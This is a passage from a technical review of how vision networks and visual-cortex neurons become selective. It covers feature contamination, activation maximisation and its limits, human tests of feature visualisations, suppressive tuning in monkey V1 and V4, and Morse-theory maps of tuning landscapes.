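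Some failures of invariance have the same cause as a hidden unit's selectivity. A network would learn to associate retrievers with lawns if most of the retrievers in its training images stood on lawns. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a hidden unit can also come to respond to lawns when they are equally common in every class.

When a hidden ReLU unit supports "retriever" against "Labrador", training adds the features of retriever photographs to its weights and subtracts those of Labrador photographs, but only for photographs that activate the unit. If half the photographs of each breed include grass and the unit is active for every photograph, the grass cancels out. If the unit is instead active for 95 per cent of retrievers and 5 per cent of Labradors, training adds 0.95 × 0.5 for grass and subtracts only 0.05 × 0.5. The net gain is proportional to 0.45,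 because most of the Labrador photographs that would have cancelled it don't activate the unit.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in networks with one hidden layer and two classes, where some features always predict the label and the background features are independent of it. After enough training, a sizeable share of the hidden units respond to both kinds of feature. The network classifies images like its training images almost perfectly, but its error becomes large when the background features change sign, because they then subtract from the units' weighted sums. If linear units replace the ReLUs, the background features cancel out and the problem disappears.

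The proof holds the output weights fixed and uses a severe change of background. The evidence for deep networks is less conclusive. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after padding the images with red pixels unrelated to the class. Pictures of what the network's units had learned showed clear traces of colour. They also trained new networks to copy the internal activations of CLIP, a network that performs unusually well on unfamiliar kinds of image. The copies did about as well as CLIP on familiar images, but on altered versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and CLIP. Their units also became less selective on the unfamiliar images. Contamination would produce that result, but other flaws in the copying might too.

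The retriever unit can therefore have a high selectivity index on ordinary photographs and still respond less when the lawn is missing. This is also a reason to test units on images of dogs in places where dogs are rarely photographed.

### Training without labels

Many of today's vision networks learn without class labels. One common method makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar outputs. A further term in the training loss keeps the network from giving every image the same output. SimCLR does this by pushing apart the outputs for different photographs, and Barlow Twins does it by making the output units carry different information.

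Such a loss directly trains the network for invariance, but only to the chosen alterations, and it doesn't use class labels. SimCLR even pushes apart the representations of two different retriever photographs, just as it does those of a retriever and a lorry. One might therefore expect units tuned to individual photographs, and the CIFAR-100 comparison by Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues partly supports this.

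Class-like tuning can also appear without training on labels. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* used a language model to assess the images that most strongly activated each neuron in DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and in diffusion models, which learn to generate images. Both contained neurons that passed this test. Among neurons with a counterpart in the other kind of model, the share that passed was higher in larger models. A likely reason for this tuning is that two crops of one photograph, such as a retriever's head and its flank, have few pixels in common. A unit that responds alike to both must respond to something they share, such as the colour and texture of the coat, which other retrievers also have.

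Networks trained without labels also learn in an order that resembles learning with labels. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) trained ResNets with three methods, Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. The independent directions in which the outputs varied appeared in steps, as the distinctions do in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, and the hidden layers changed at the same moments. The size of these directions cannot show whether the early steps correspond to broad categories such as dogs and vehicles.

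Different kinds of training without labels produce different tuning. Mohan and colleagues measured how closely the similarity between a layer's responses to two striped patterns matched the similarity between the patterns' orientations. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 kept this match up to about 60 per cent of their depth. AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next piece of its input, had lost most of it by 10 per cent. In MAE, which learns to fill in missing parts of images, the match was still getting stronger at the last layer, and the network does poorly at naming objects without further training.

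The choice of alterations matters most for classes that look alike. A network that has learned to give the same output when a photograph's colours change ignores coat colour, which helps distinguish some breeds. Training with labels corrects this, because confusing two breeds produces an error that teaches the network to use coat colour again. Without labels, the network can tell the two breeds apart only if they differ in some feature that survives the alterations.

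## What a neuron's preferred image does and does not show

Researchers often study what a hidden unit responds to by finding its preferred image, the image that activates it most strongly. They either search a collection of photographs for this image or synthesise it by activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. A preferred image that looks like a golden retriever may not be enough to call the unit a golden retriever detector.

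### Making the image

Activation maximisation is training turned around: the weights stay fixed while the image changes. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Start from random noise, x.
2. Compute the unit's activation, f(x).
3. Use backpropagation to find how f(x) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
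4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat. Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 steps.

The four-pixel unit from the start of the report makes a simple example. Its weights were 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the image 56, 231, 24, 2 gave it a total of −96.8. For a single weighted sum, the slopes in step 3 are just the weights. With η = 10, one step changes the image to 58, 226, 25, 22 and raises the total to −53.8. Later steps push every pixel to its limit, and the search ends at 255, 0, 255, 255 with a total of 587.6. (The search has to climb the total before the ReLU. While the total is negative the ReLU's output stays at zero, so there is no slope to follow.)

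On a deep network this bare procedure seldom gives a picture anyone can recognise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that it produces noise and fine repetitive patterns to which the network responds strongly. They think these are closely related to adversarial examples, images with small changes that mislead a network. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, a penalty R(x) that is high for unnatural images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

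x* = arg max [f(x) − R(x)]

which means the image x for which the bracket is largest. Some penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also discourages real edges. Another approach shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.

The strongest constraint is an image generator, which turns a list of numbers (a latent code) into a realistic picture. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels. This gives the most lifelike results, but it is hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, avoided generators because a face-shaped result might only reflect what the generator had learned about faces.

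For a readout unit, the search can maximise either the score or the probability. The probability of "golden retriever" rises if the retriever score rises, but also if the Labrador score falls. Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the score because a high probability need not mean a high score, and *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the score also gives better-looking images. However, maximising the retriever score does not constrain the Labrador score, so the resulting image could activate the Labrador unit even more.

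Photographs from a dataset contain no unnatural patterns, and they can show what activates a unit weakly or moderately as well as strongly. But features occur together in photographs. If the ones that activate a unit most strongly all show retrievers on lawns, the unit may be responding to the coat, the snout or the grass. A synthesised image should in principle separate these features, because the search that produces it adds only what raises the activation.

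### From a picture to a label

To call a unit a golden retriever detector because its preferred image looks like one is to reason roughly as follows:

1. The image found is the one that excites the unit most.
2. It resembles whatever excites the unit in ordinary photographs.
3. The response falls as images become less like it.
4. The image therefore shows what the unit detects.

Each of the three claims that support the conclusion can fail without the others.

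### Is it the strongest image?

Gradient ascent stops at a peak of the tuning landscape, which may not be the highest one. A regulariser can also move the peak. Suppose the search on the four-pixel unit subtracts half the total difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels from the unit's response. The image 255, 0, 255, 255 then scores 587.6 − 255 = 332.6, while a plain white strip scores 460.1, the highest possible score. The search returns the white strip, although the other image excites the unit more. The white strip also does not show that brightness in the second pixel suppresses the unit.

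The image with the highest response may not be the easiest for people to recognise, even among images made by one method. Bladon and Bent worked with TRIBE v2, a network that predicts human brain activity from video. They synthesised still images to raise its prediction for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. The search ran from five random starts, and all five resulting images contained facial features, but the one with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. The clearest face their method had produced was also not a maximum of the predicted response.

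Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by inspection. That is sensible for illustration, but the image shown may not be the strongest one found, and someone who expects a face will probably pick the image that looks most like one. Five starts judged by eye are weak evidence, and the target was the average over a brain region rather than a single unit. Still, the procedure rewards images for being recognisable to people only through the regulariser.

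### Does it resemble what excites the unit in ordinary use?

A synthesised image usually excites a unit far more than any photograph does. In the TRIBE v2 study, the predicted response was 0.34 for the synthesised face and 0.08 for a photograph of a face, though the comparison used only one photograph. The synthesised image therefore lies outside the range of images the unit receives in ordinary use, and the unit's response to it may be a poor guide to how it responds to photographs.

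Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately altered networks so that a unit's preferred image no longer reflected how it responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images and switches the readout units' behaviour accordingly. The units responded to photographs much as before, but activation maximisation now returned other units' preferred images, or the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 yield nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

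Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like that, and Geirhos and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They also tested unaltered networks. If a synthesised cat shows how the network processes cats, it should activate much the same units across the layers as photographs of cats do. Using the similarity between photographs of the same class as the standard, they found that the synthesised images took largely different paths through the network. This is a good reason for caution, but the images can still be informative. An image that exaggerates fur could activate an unusual mix of units and still correctly indicate that a unit responds to fur.

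Geirhos and colleagues also proved that preferred images are guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, and only if one already knows a lot about the network. The bell-shaped model neuron of Zoccolan and colleagues is an easy case because, once its formula and width are known, the location of its peak determines its response to every other image. Nobody has such a formula in advance for a hidden unit in a deep network, and without one, the unit's preferred image reveals little about how it responds to other images. The proof concerns only guarantees and does not establish how useful preferred images are in practice.

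#### What people can predict from the pictures

If preferred images explain a unit, people who look at them should be able to predict its responses. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs excited it more, one from the top of the channel's range of responses and one from the bottom.

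With synthesised references, participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With photographs as references, they reached 92 per cent and were faster and more confident. With only one reference image, they scored 65 per cent for synthesised images and 73 for photographs. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave the same pattern, and experts did no better than lay people. The test is a fair one for the claim of resemblance because photographs are what the network has to process in use, although reference photographs may have an advantage when the test images are photographs too.

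Synthesised images are supposed to help people distinguish what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which this advantage should show. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. The square lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more.

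The 323 crowd workers and two experts were right about 67 per cent of the time with synthesised references. Accuracy was almost the same with photographs or a mixture of the two. It fell to 60 per cent without references, perhaps because covering the main object is usually a good guess. Synthesised images therefore improved on guessing by about seven percentage points and had no clear advantage over photographs, even in the task that should have suited them best.

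Newer networks are no easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With reference photographs, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and they did no better on any of them than on InceptionV1, the oldest. Photographs helped people more than synthesised images wherever the researchers compared the two, even for a robust network (one trained to withstand small worst-case changes to its input). Such training did make the synthesised images more helpful.

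All these tests are much easier than the retriever problem. For a retriever unit, participants would usually be choosing between a golden retriever, which activates the unit strongly, and something like a lorry, which activates it weakly. They could answer every such question correctly without knowing how the unit responds to Labradors.

### Does the response fall away from the image?

The 2023 study also bears on the claim that the response falls as images become less like the preferred one. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the extreme test photographs with less extreme ones, people's accuracy dropped sharply. Extreme images evidently don't give people a good sense of the middle of a unit's range, where most photographs lie. The next section describes maps that directly measure the response around a peak.

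The response can also rise again far from the peak. A unit may have several quite different kinds of preferred image, which researchers call facets. Nguyen and colleagues looked for them in a variant of AlexNet. For each readout unit they did the following:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the unit's class.
2. Sort them into ten groups according to the activations they produce in a late hidden layer.
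3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group.
4. Run activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

The unit for "bell pepper" produced images of a single red pepper, a group of yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. The unit for "grocery store" produced images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Hidden units also had facets from the third layer onwards, and these became more diverse with depth. A retriever unit might likewise have one peak for a close-up of the head and another for a whole dog running on grass, and a single preferred image would show only one of them.

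A neuron may respond to a facet of its class even if the search never produces an image of it. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper, the search turned it into a whole pepper. They suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, that the starting image may have been too weak a hint, or that the activation peak for whole peppers may attract searches from many different starting images. The same explanations would be possible if no search ever produced a swimming retriever.

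They also found that the network classified some images made to excite the "grocery store" unit as "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" only in second place. A regularised search can therefore find an image that strongly excites one readout unit but excites another even more. Similarly, the network could label an image made for a retriever unit as a Labrador.

A hidden unit's preferred image can also hide the variety of things the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues took the starting images for their search from photographs that strongly excite the unit. For one unit, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck both led to an image of a yellow dog, so the unit may respond to much more than dogs. Another unit's preferred image seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver. The photographs that most excited that unit included both, along with whales and sharks,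 so "something underwater" might be a better label.

The word "multifaceted" has a second meaning. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sadeghi, 2018) uses it for units whose top 100 images come from many classes, and finds more of them in the lower layers of VGG-16. Nguyen and colleagues found more visual variety in higher layers. Both findings can be true because the patches that best excite an edge detector may come from hundreds of classes and all look alike, whereas a deep unit may respond to a few classes that look very different.

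*Feature Visualization* looks for variety in another way, by synthesising several images at once and rewarding differences between them. One unit in InceptionV1 at first seemed to respond to the top of a dog's head, because its preferred image had two eyes and downward curves. The more varied set included images with no eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and the unit responded to one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

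A spoon looks very different from a dog's head, yet it shares the feature the unit responds to. We therefore can't judge how similar an image is to the preferred image until we know which features the unit uses, and the preferred image was supposed to reveal them. Asking for varied images can also introduce features, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the unit. A later section covers searches designed to find very different images that produce the same activation.

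### The other end of the range

A preferred image also leaves out whatever suppresses a unit. The retriever unit wired by hand earlier had a weight of −1 on sleek coats, so its preferred image would not show one. But a unit that ignored sleek coats would probably not show one either, since adding it would not raise the activation. The two units could have identical preferred images and still respond very differently to a sleek-coated Labrador.

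Many neurons in the visual cortex seem to have a specific feature that suppresses them. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while monkeys looked at thousands of photographs. They then built a digital twin of each neuron, a network trained to predict the neuron's responses to images the monkey never saw. The predictions were accurate enough to use for 443 of the V1 neurons and 205 of the V4 neurons. They ran 1.2 million photographs through these twins, far more than an animal could view in a recording session.

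Some neurons responded to a small share of the photographs and stayed near their resting rate for the rest. Most neurons in both areas were less sparse. They fired steadily even when the monkey saw a blank grey screen, and photographs could raise or lower that rate. For these neurons, the least exciting photographs resembled one another about as much as the most exciting ones did. A V4 neuron might respond strongly to one arrangement of contours or colours and be suppressed by another. The suppressing feature often seemed unrelated to the exciting one and was not simply its opposite.

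Surprisingly, the least exciting images for a real neuron had something in common. Some images must excite a neuron least, but they need not share a theme. As a control, the researchers simulated two types of textbook V1 cell, and neither matched the real neurons. The least exciting images for a simulated complex cell had no common theme, and those for a simulated simple cell were shifted versions of its preferred pattern.

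The recordings partly support the predictions. Of the 75 or 150 test photographs that the monkeys saw, the one predicted to be least exciting usually drew a response below baseline in the less sparse neurons. Predictions of the weakest image were poor for sparse neurons, because their responses could hardly fall below baseline. The most extreme suppressing images, whether synthesised or selected from the 1.2 million, have been tested only on the digital twins.

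*Letting the neural code speak*, which used the same recordings, concludes that the most exciting images alone capture "only half of the encoding axis" of such neurons. Even the full axis, from the most to the least exciting images, is far from the whole of a neuron's tuning. In the less sparse V4 neurons, similarity to both sets of images together explained on average only 23 per cent of the variation in predicted responses. Both sets contributed, since replacing either with random images lowered that figure significantly.

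In an artificial unit, the ReLU hides suppression, so researchers looking for suppressing features have to search for images that make the total before the ReLU as low as possible. For a retriever unit, this search might turn up a sleek coat. It might equally turn up a lorry or a brick wall, which would leave open whether a Labrador's features suppress the unit.

### Descriptions in words

A description in words can cover both ends of a neuron's range and also state what the neuron ignores. *Letting the neural code speak* produced such descriptions automatically and tested them:

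1. A digital twin selects the 15 most and 15 least exciting photographs for a neuron.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, describes each photograph in detail. From these descriptions, it writes a short hypothesis about what excites the neuron and another about what suppresses it.
3. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, makes new pictures from each hypothesis.
4. A program adjusts the position, size and angle of the pictures, and the digital twin predicts the neuron's response.

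A hypothesis about excitation passed if its best picture produced a higher predicted response than 95 per cent of photographs. For suppression, the predicted response had to be in the lowest 5 per cent. Random photographs adjusted in the same way served as a comparison.

| Share of neurons that passed | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 96.1% | 8.8% |
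| V4, suppression | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, excitation | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap between the columns is large, so the descriptions do contain information about the neurons. Suppression in V1 was the exception, perhaps because exact angles and stripe widths are hard to describe in words. This procedure is better than just looking at a picture and naming it, because a wrong description can fail the test.

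It is less clear how precise the descriptions are. The top 5 per cent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, as many as 50 ImageNet classes contain. If a neuron preferred golden retrievers and responded next most strongly to other dogs, a picture of a Labrador would pass easily. The stricter cut-off of the top 1 per cent, which 84.4 per cent of V4 neurons passed for excitation, still includes as many photographs as ten classes contain, enough for the whole "retriever-like" group. Because only the best picture counts, a description can also pass even if most pictures that fit it excite the neuron weakly.

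*Letting the neural code speak* acknowledges two further limits. The study tested the new pictures only on the digital twins, not on the monkeys. The twins, the language model and the image generator were also all trained on similar photographs, which may partly explain why their results agree. The comparison with random photographs makes it unlikely that this overlap explains the whole result, but it can't show whether the descriptions would hold for unusual kinds of image.

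### Testing a retriever-like image

Suppose activation maximisation on a hidden unit produces a convincing image of a golden retriever. The fur unit, the unit matched to one photograph and the retriever unit from the first section could all have that preferred image. The image is decent evidence that something in it excites the unit, but it doesn't show that the unit responds to all golden retrievers or that it responds less to Labradors.

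To test for coverage, researchers can run many golden retriever photographs through the network, including some from outside the training set, and look at the weakest responses as well as the average. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, which is enough to expose a unit that responds to only one kind of view, but probably not enough to include rare cases such as a retriever swimming at dusk. Researchers would have to collect those photographs deliberately, sort them by pose, lighting and background, and check the unit's response in each group. They can use facets to help choose the groups.

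Testing whether the unit responds less to Labradors requires photographs of Labradors, preferably in the same poses and places as the retrievers. Fifty photographs of each breed can be matched into 2,500 pairs, and the share of pairs in which the retriever gets the higher activation measures how well the unit ranks the two breeds. A unit that responded only to fur would score near 50 per cent. Editing a retriever photograph so that only the coat changes, to a sleek one, would then show whether the coat itself lowers the response.

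Ordinary Labrador photographs may still miss the Labradors that most excite the golden retriever unit, but activation maximisation can help find them. A researcher can start from a Labrador photograph and search for the image that excites the unit most while people would still call it a Labrador. An image generator restricted to realistic Labradors would help, because an unrestricted search would probably add patterns that people can't see. If some realistic Labradors excite the unit as much as typical golden retrievers do, the label "golden retriever detector" is wrong.

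## What maps of the tuning landscape show

A unit's preferred image is one peak in its tuning landscape. Whether the unit responds to a whole class also depends on how quickly its response falls as the image changes, whether it falls equally in every direction, and whether there are other peaks. Neuroscientists have begun to map these landscapes in monkeys and in artificial networks, using image generators to change one picture smoothly into another.

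### How contours reveal peaks

The shape of a unit's level sets, the contours of its landscape, reveals where the peaks are. Suppose a retriever unit has a peak of 10 at a close-up of a dog's head and another of 7 at a whole dog running. The best route between them dips to 4, and the ground falls to zero all around. The contours then change with height:

| Activation | Contour |
|---|---|
| Above 10 | None |
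| Between 7 and 10 | One loop, around the close-up |
| Between 4 and 7 | Two loops, one around each peak |
| Between 0 and 4 | One loop around both peaks |

The pattern changes only at 10, 7 and 4, the heights of the two peaks and of the pass between them. This follows from Morse theory, the branch of mathematics that studies shapes through their level sets. On a smooth landscape, loops can appear, merge, split or vanish only at the height of a peak, a pass or the bottom of a hollow. If the contour is one loop at 8 and two loops at 6, one of these points must lie at a height between 6 and 8, even if nobody has tested the image at the second peak. The mapmaker still has to check that the response rises inside the new loop, because a hollow produces a loop too. On a map with edges, a contour can also become an open line by running off the side, which is not evidence of a second peak.

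A real landscape has far more than two dimensions. If a generator makes images from 4,096 numbers, a typical level set has 4,095 dimensions. From almost any image, a very small step in any of 4,095 independent directions then leaves the activation unchanged. Researchers can't draw a surface with thousands of dimensions, so they either cut a two-dimensional section through the landscape or sample points from it.

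### Mapping the ground around a peak

Photographs are too different from one another to show how a neuron's response falls away from its peak. In *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, Wang (2023) measured the distances between photographs with LPIPS, which compares two images' activations in a trained convolutional network and is meant to match human judgements of similarity. Two random ImageNet photographs were 0.56 apart on average. In a set of 50,000, a photograph's nearest neighbour was still 0.36 away on average, and only 121 of 1,000 photographs had any neighbour within 0.3. Some neurons' peaks were narrower than these distances, so even a very large set of photographs could miss the fall in response around them.

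Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, used an image generator to fill the gaps. They recorded from two monkeys, with electrodes at the border of V1 and V2, in V4, and in the posterior part of IT. Each session had two stages, which Wang's dissertation describes in detail:

1. Show the monkey 30 texture-like synthetic images, each for a tenth of a second, and count the spikes that follow each one.
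2. Have an evolutionary algorithm use the counts to propose 40 new latent codes that should raise the firing rate, and turn these into images.
3. Repeat for about half an hour, until the rate stops rising.
4. Lay an 11 by 11 grid over a hemisphere of latent codes centred roughly on the evolved image, and record the response to each of its 101 different images.

The first three steps perform activation maximisation without a gradient, because nobody can compute one for a living brain. To choose the hemisphere, Wang and Ponce found the three main directions in which the codes had moved during the search. The first led roughly to the evolved image, and they used the other two as the directions for the map. All codes on the hemisphere have the same length, because a longer code in this generator mostly raises the contrast. Nearest neighbours on the maps were on average only 0.087 apart by LPIPS.

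About 79 per cent of 91 searches raised the firing rate significantly. The best images on the maps drew 229 spikes a second on average, compared with 145 for the best photograph tested and 181 for the best of a set of simple curved shapes. (Most recording sites picked up several neurons at once, and single neurons had somewhat narrower peaks.)

The maps were smooth and usually had one hill. A bell-shaped surface explained a median of 72 per cent of the variation in a map, and noise in the recordings meant that no description could explain more than about 88 per cent. The response fell at a similar rate in every direction on the map. Wang and Ponce conclude that the neurons behave like radial basis functions, whose value depends only on the distance from a centre, as in the bell-shaped model neuron of Zoccolan and colleagues. On this view, a neuron has a preferred combination of features,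 its prototype, and its firing rate indicates how close an image is to that prototype.

### Sharper peaks that depend on more features

Peaks became sharper from V1 to V4 to IT. The fitted surface's sharpness parameter, κ, averaged 0.72 in V1, 1.82 in V4 and 3.19 in IT. For a round hill, the fitted response is proportional to exp(κ cos θ) plus a constant, where θ is the angle from the peak. With these values, the response falls halfway from its peak to its level at the edge of the hemisphere after about 54 degrees in V1, 45 in V4 and 37 in IT.

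Part of this roundness comes from the way the maps were made. If a unit only computes a weighted sum of the latent numbers, and all codes have the same length, its response is proportional to the cosine of the angle from its best code. Its map is therefore also a smooth, round hill, which has fallen halfway by 60 degrees. *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (Tsai and Cox, 2015) uses the same cosine curve as the baseline for a unit with no special invariance or selectivity. The average V1 hill is only a little sharper than this curve, so its round shape is weak evidence of a stored prototype. The evidence is better in IT, where the response falls considerably faster than the cosine.

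Wang also found the sharpening with depth in all seven artificial networks tested, including VGG-16 and AlexNet, so it does not depend on anything unique to brains.

A further experiment limited the search to 50 randomly chosen dimensions of the generator's 4,096. At V1 and V2 sites, the restricted search raised firing as much as the full one. At V4 sites it produced on average 84 per cent of the full increase, and at IT sites 71 per cent. Full searches took longer to level off in higher areas, with about 12 rounds in V1 and V2, 21 in V4 and 29 in IT.

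To explain all three trends, Wang and Ponce simulated neurons with the same bell-shaped formula as the model of Zoccolan and colleagues. Only D of the 4,096 latent numbers had an appreciable effect on a simulated neuron. Raising D slowed the search, narrowed the hill on the map and made the restriction to 50 dimensions more damaging. The hill narrows because a step across the map changes many latent numbers at once, and when D is larger, more of that change falls on numbers that affect the neuron. On average, those numbers account for 1 per cent of a random step's squared length when D is 40 and 10 per cent when D is 400. The simulations suggest that neurons in higher areas depend on more features, though a narrower tuning width could account for part of the pattern.

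Wang examined the number of dimensions more directly in AlexNet, by measuring how sharply the response curves at its peak in each independent direction. For units in the first layer, a few directions accounted for nearly all the curvature, while in the last three layers it was spread over many more. A deep unit is therefore sensitive to more kinds of change in its preferred image. The number of directions doesn't show whether they separate a retriever from a Labrador or one pose of a retriever from another.

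### What the contours look like in the cortex

In a later paper, Wang and Ponce applied Morse theory to 90 of these cortical maps. They drew contours at 21 heights on each map and counted the loops and open lines at each. Their main index was the lowest height at which the contour was still a single loop. The index is low for a narrow, isolated hill, because the contour stays a single loop a long way down. It is higher for a rugged map with several peaks, where the loop breaks up near the top.

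The index fell from V1 through V4 to IT, and its correlation with processing stage was −0.565. IT maps more often had one narrow hill surrounded by low ground, whereas V1 maps more often had several peaks on high ground. In the same kind of map for units in a robust ResNet50, the index had a correlation of −0.589 with layer depth.

The index doesn't distinguish between a single loop that ends because a second peak appears and one that ends because a broad slope reaches the edge of the map. Noise may also have affected the index, since random variation in firing creates false peaks and the V1 maps were noisier than the others. Wang and Ponce smoothed each map according to its noise. The artificial units, which have no noise, showed much the same trend, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause.

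A more basic limit is that each map shows only a thin slice of the full landscape. If two contours join on the map, they also join in the full landscape, because the path between them is made of real images. But two peaks that look separate may be connected by a ridge outside the slice, so the maps show only that many IT peaks are isolated within a slice, not among all images.

#### A neuron that tolerates hue

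Some contours correspond to a change that people can easily name. For one IT neuron, the search led to a round, reddish-pink object. The contour around this peak, at 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum response, was a loop of similar round objects whose colours ran through the hue circle. The neuron also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, though less than to the evolved image, so it seems fairly tolerant of changes in colour.

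Every smooth peak has a loop around it, but this one was unusual because a single familiar property, hue, described the images along it. More often, Wang and Ponce could find no simple name for the change along a contour, and they give examples from V1, V4 and IT. They suggest that a neuron's response depends on several features, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another.

For example, the retriever unit wired by hand earlier, with the response L + R + W − S − 8, had a response of 7 to the retriever facing left. Raising the head input L from 8 to 9 and lowering the wavy-hair input W from 7 to 6 keeps the response at 7. This gives the picture a clearer head and a slightly straighter coat, a combined change that has no everyday name.

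Standard tests of invariance use named changes, such as rotation, shift and blur. If Wang and Ponce are right, these cover only a small part of what a neuron tolerates. Unnamed trade-offs also matter for telling similar classes apart, because a Labrador with an unusually clear head might activate a neuron as strongly as a retriever with a blurred one. A later section describes searches for very different images that produce the same activation, including the method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*.

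### Ridges in the middle of a network, separate peaks near the end

Cortical recordings are too short to explore a landscape far from one peak, but an artificial network has no such limit. Wang and Ponce therefore sampled level sets across the generator's whole image space for 60 units in each of six layers of the robust ResNet50. For each unit they first found a peak image I*. They then searched for a latent code z that made this quantity as small as possible:

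|f(G(z)) − c| + β D(G(z), I*)

Here G(z) is the image generated from code z, c is the target activation, and D is the LPIPS distance from the peak image I*. The first term keeps the search near the chosen level set. The second term pulls the image towards I* when β = 5 and pushes it as far away as possible when β = −5.

A local search began at the peak, and a global search began at a random code. The study took 792,000 optimisation runs, with 11 activation levels, five search conditions and 40 repeats for each unit.

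A local search could in principle reach the most distant images at a given activation if all the images at that activation form one connected region. If they form separate regions, the local search should stay in its own region while some global searches land in others. In every layer, global searches ended further from I* on average than local searches did. The ratio of global to local distance was 1.53 and 1.62 in two middle layers and larger in the highest ones. Wang and Ponce conclude that the landscapes have several peaks with no ridge joining them all, and that the peaks are better connected in the middle layers than near the output.

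Wang and Ponce measured the shape of a single peak by comparing the distances from the peak to the furthest and nearest images that a local search found at the same activation. The ratio of these distances is 1 for a perfectly round peak. In the middle layers the ratio was large, so a unit there might respond almost equally along one direction and lose its response quickly along another. In the second-to-last layer the ratio averaged 1.77, which they describe as surprisingly close to round.

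If the peak is a simple dome, a ratio of 1.77 means that the response curves downward about three times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the flattest (1.77² ≈ 3.1). The units are round by comparison with those in the middle layers, where the flat directions could serve directly as invariances. Wang and Ponce also stress that the round description holds only near a peak. Images from other parts of the same level set did not follow the same relation between distance and activation, so one radial basis function cannot describe a unit's whole landscape.

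### Are the peaks really separate and round?

The case for separate peaks depends on a gradient search being able to explore all of a connected region. Wang and Ponce state this assumption, but it is a strong one. A connected region with thousands of dimensions may have narrow passages and dead ends, and a search that always moves away from I* can stop in a dead end even when a longer route exists. The average distances show that local searches reached less of the level set, which is good evidence that some peaks are hard to reach from others but weaker evidence that no route exists.

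Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found paths from an image of one class to an image that looks like another, along which a network's confidence in the first class stays high. They started from a photograph of a goose that a ResNet-50 classified correctly and moved it in small steps towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the move that would have changed the network's confidence in "goose", then added a tiny correction to restore any confidence lost. The final picture looked like a terrier to people, but the network still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. The confidence also stayed high along the straight line between the goose photograph and the final picture. Other pairs of classes gave similar results, and so did a robust version of the network.

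The two studies are compatible. Balasubramanian and colleagues could change every pixel, while Wang and Ponce used only images that their generator can make. Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured the softmax probability of a class, which is close to 1 for a wide range of scores, so its level sets are much broader than those of a hidden unit's activation. Still, their study shows that peaks that appear separate when one kind of search explores one set of images can be connected through images outside that set.

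Roundness depends on how one measures distance. Stretching one axis of a map turns a circle into an ellipse without changing the landscape. LPIPS is based on the activations of a trained network, so it gives little weight to changes that barely affect such networks. The landscape of a unit near the end of a classifier may look round partly because the unit and LPIPS are sensitive to similar changes. Wang and Ponce interpret roundness partly as a sign that a description of images suits the neuron.

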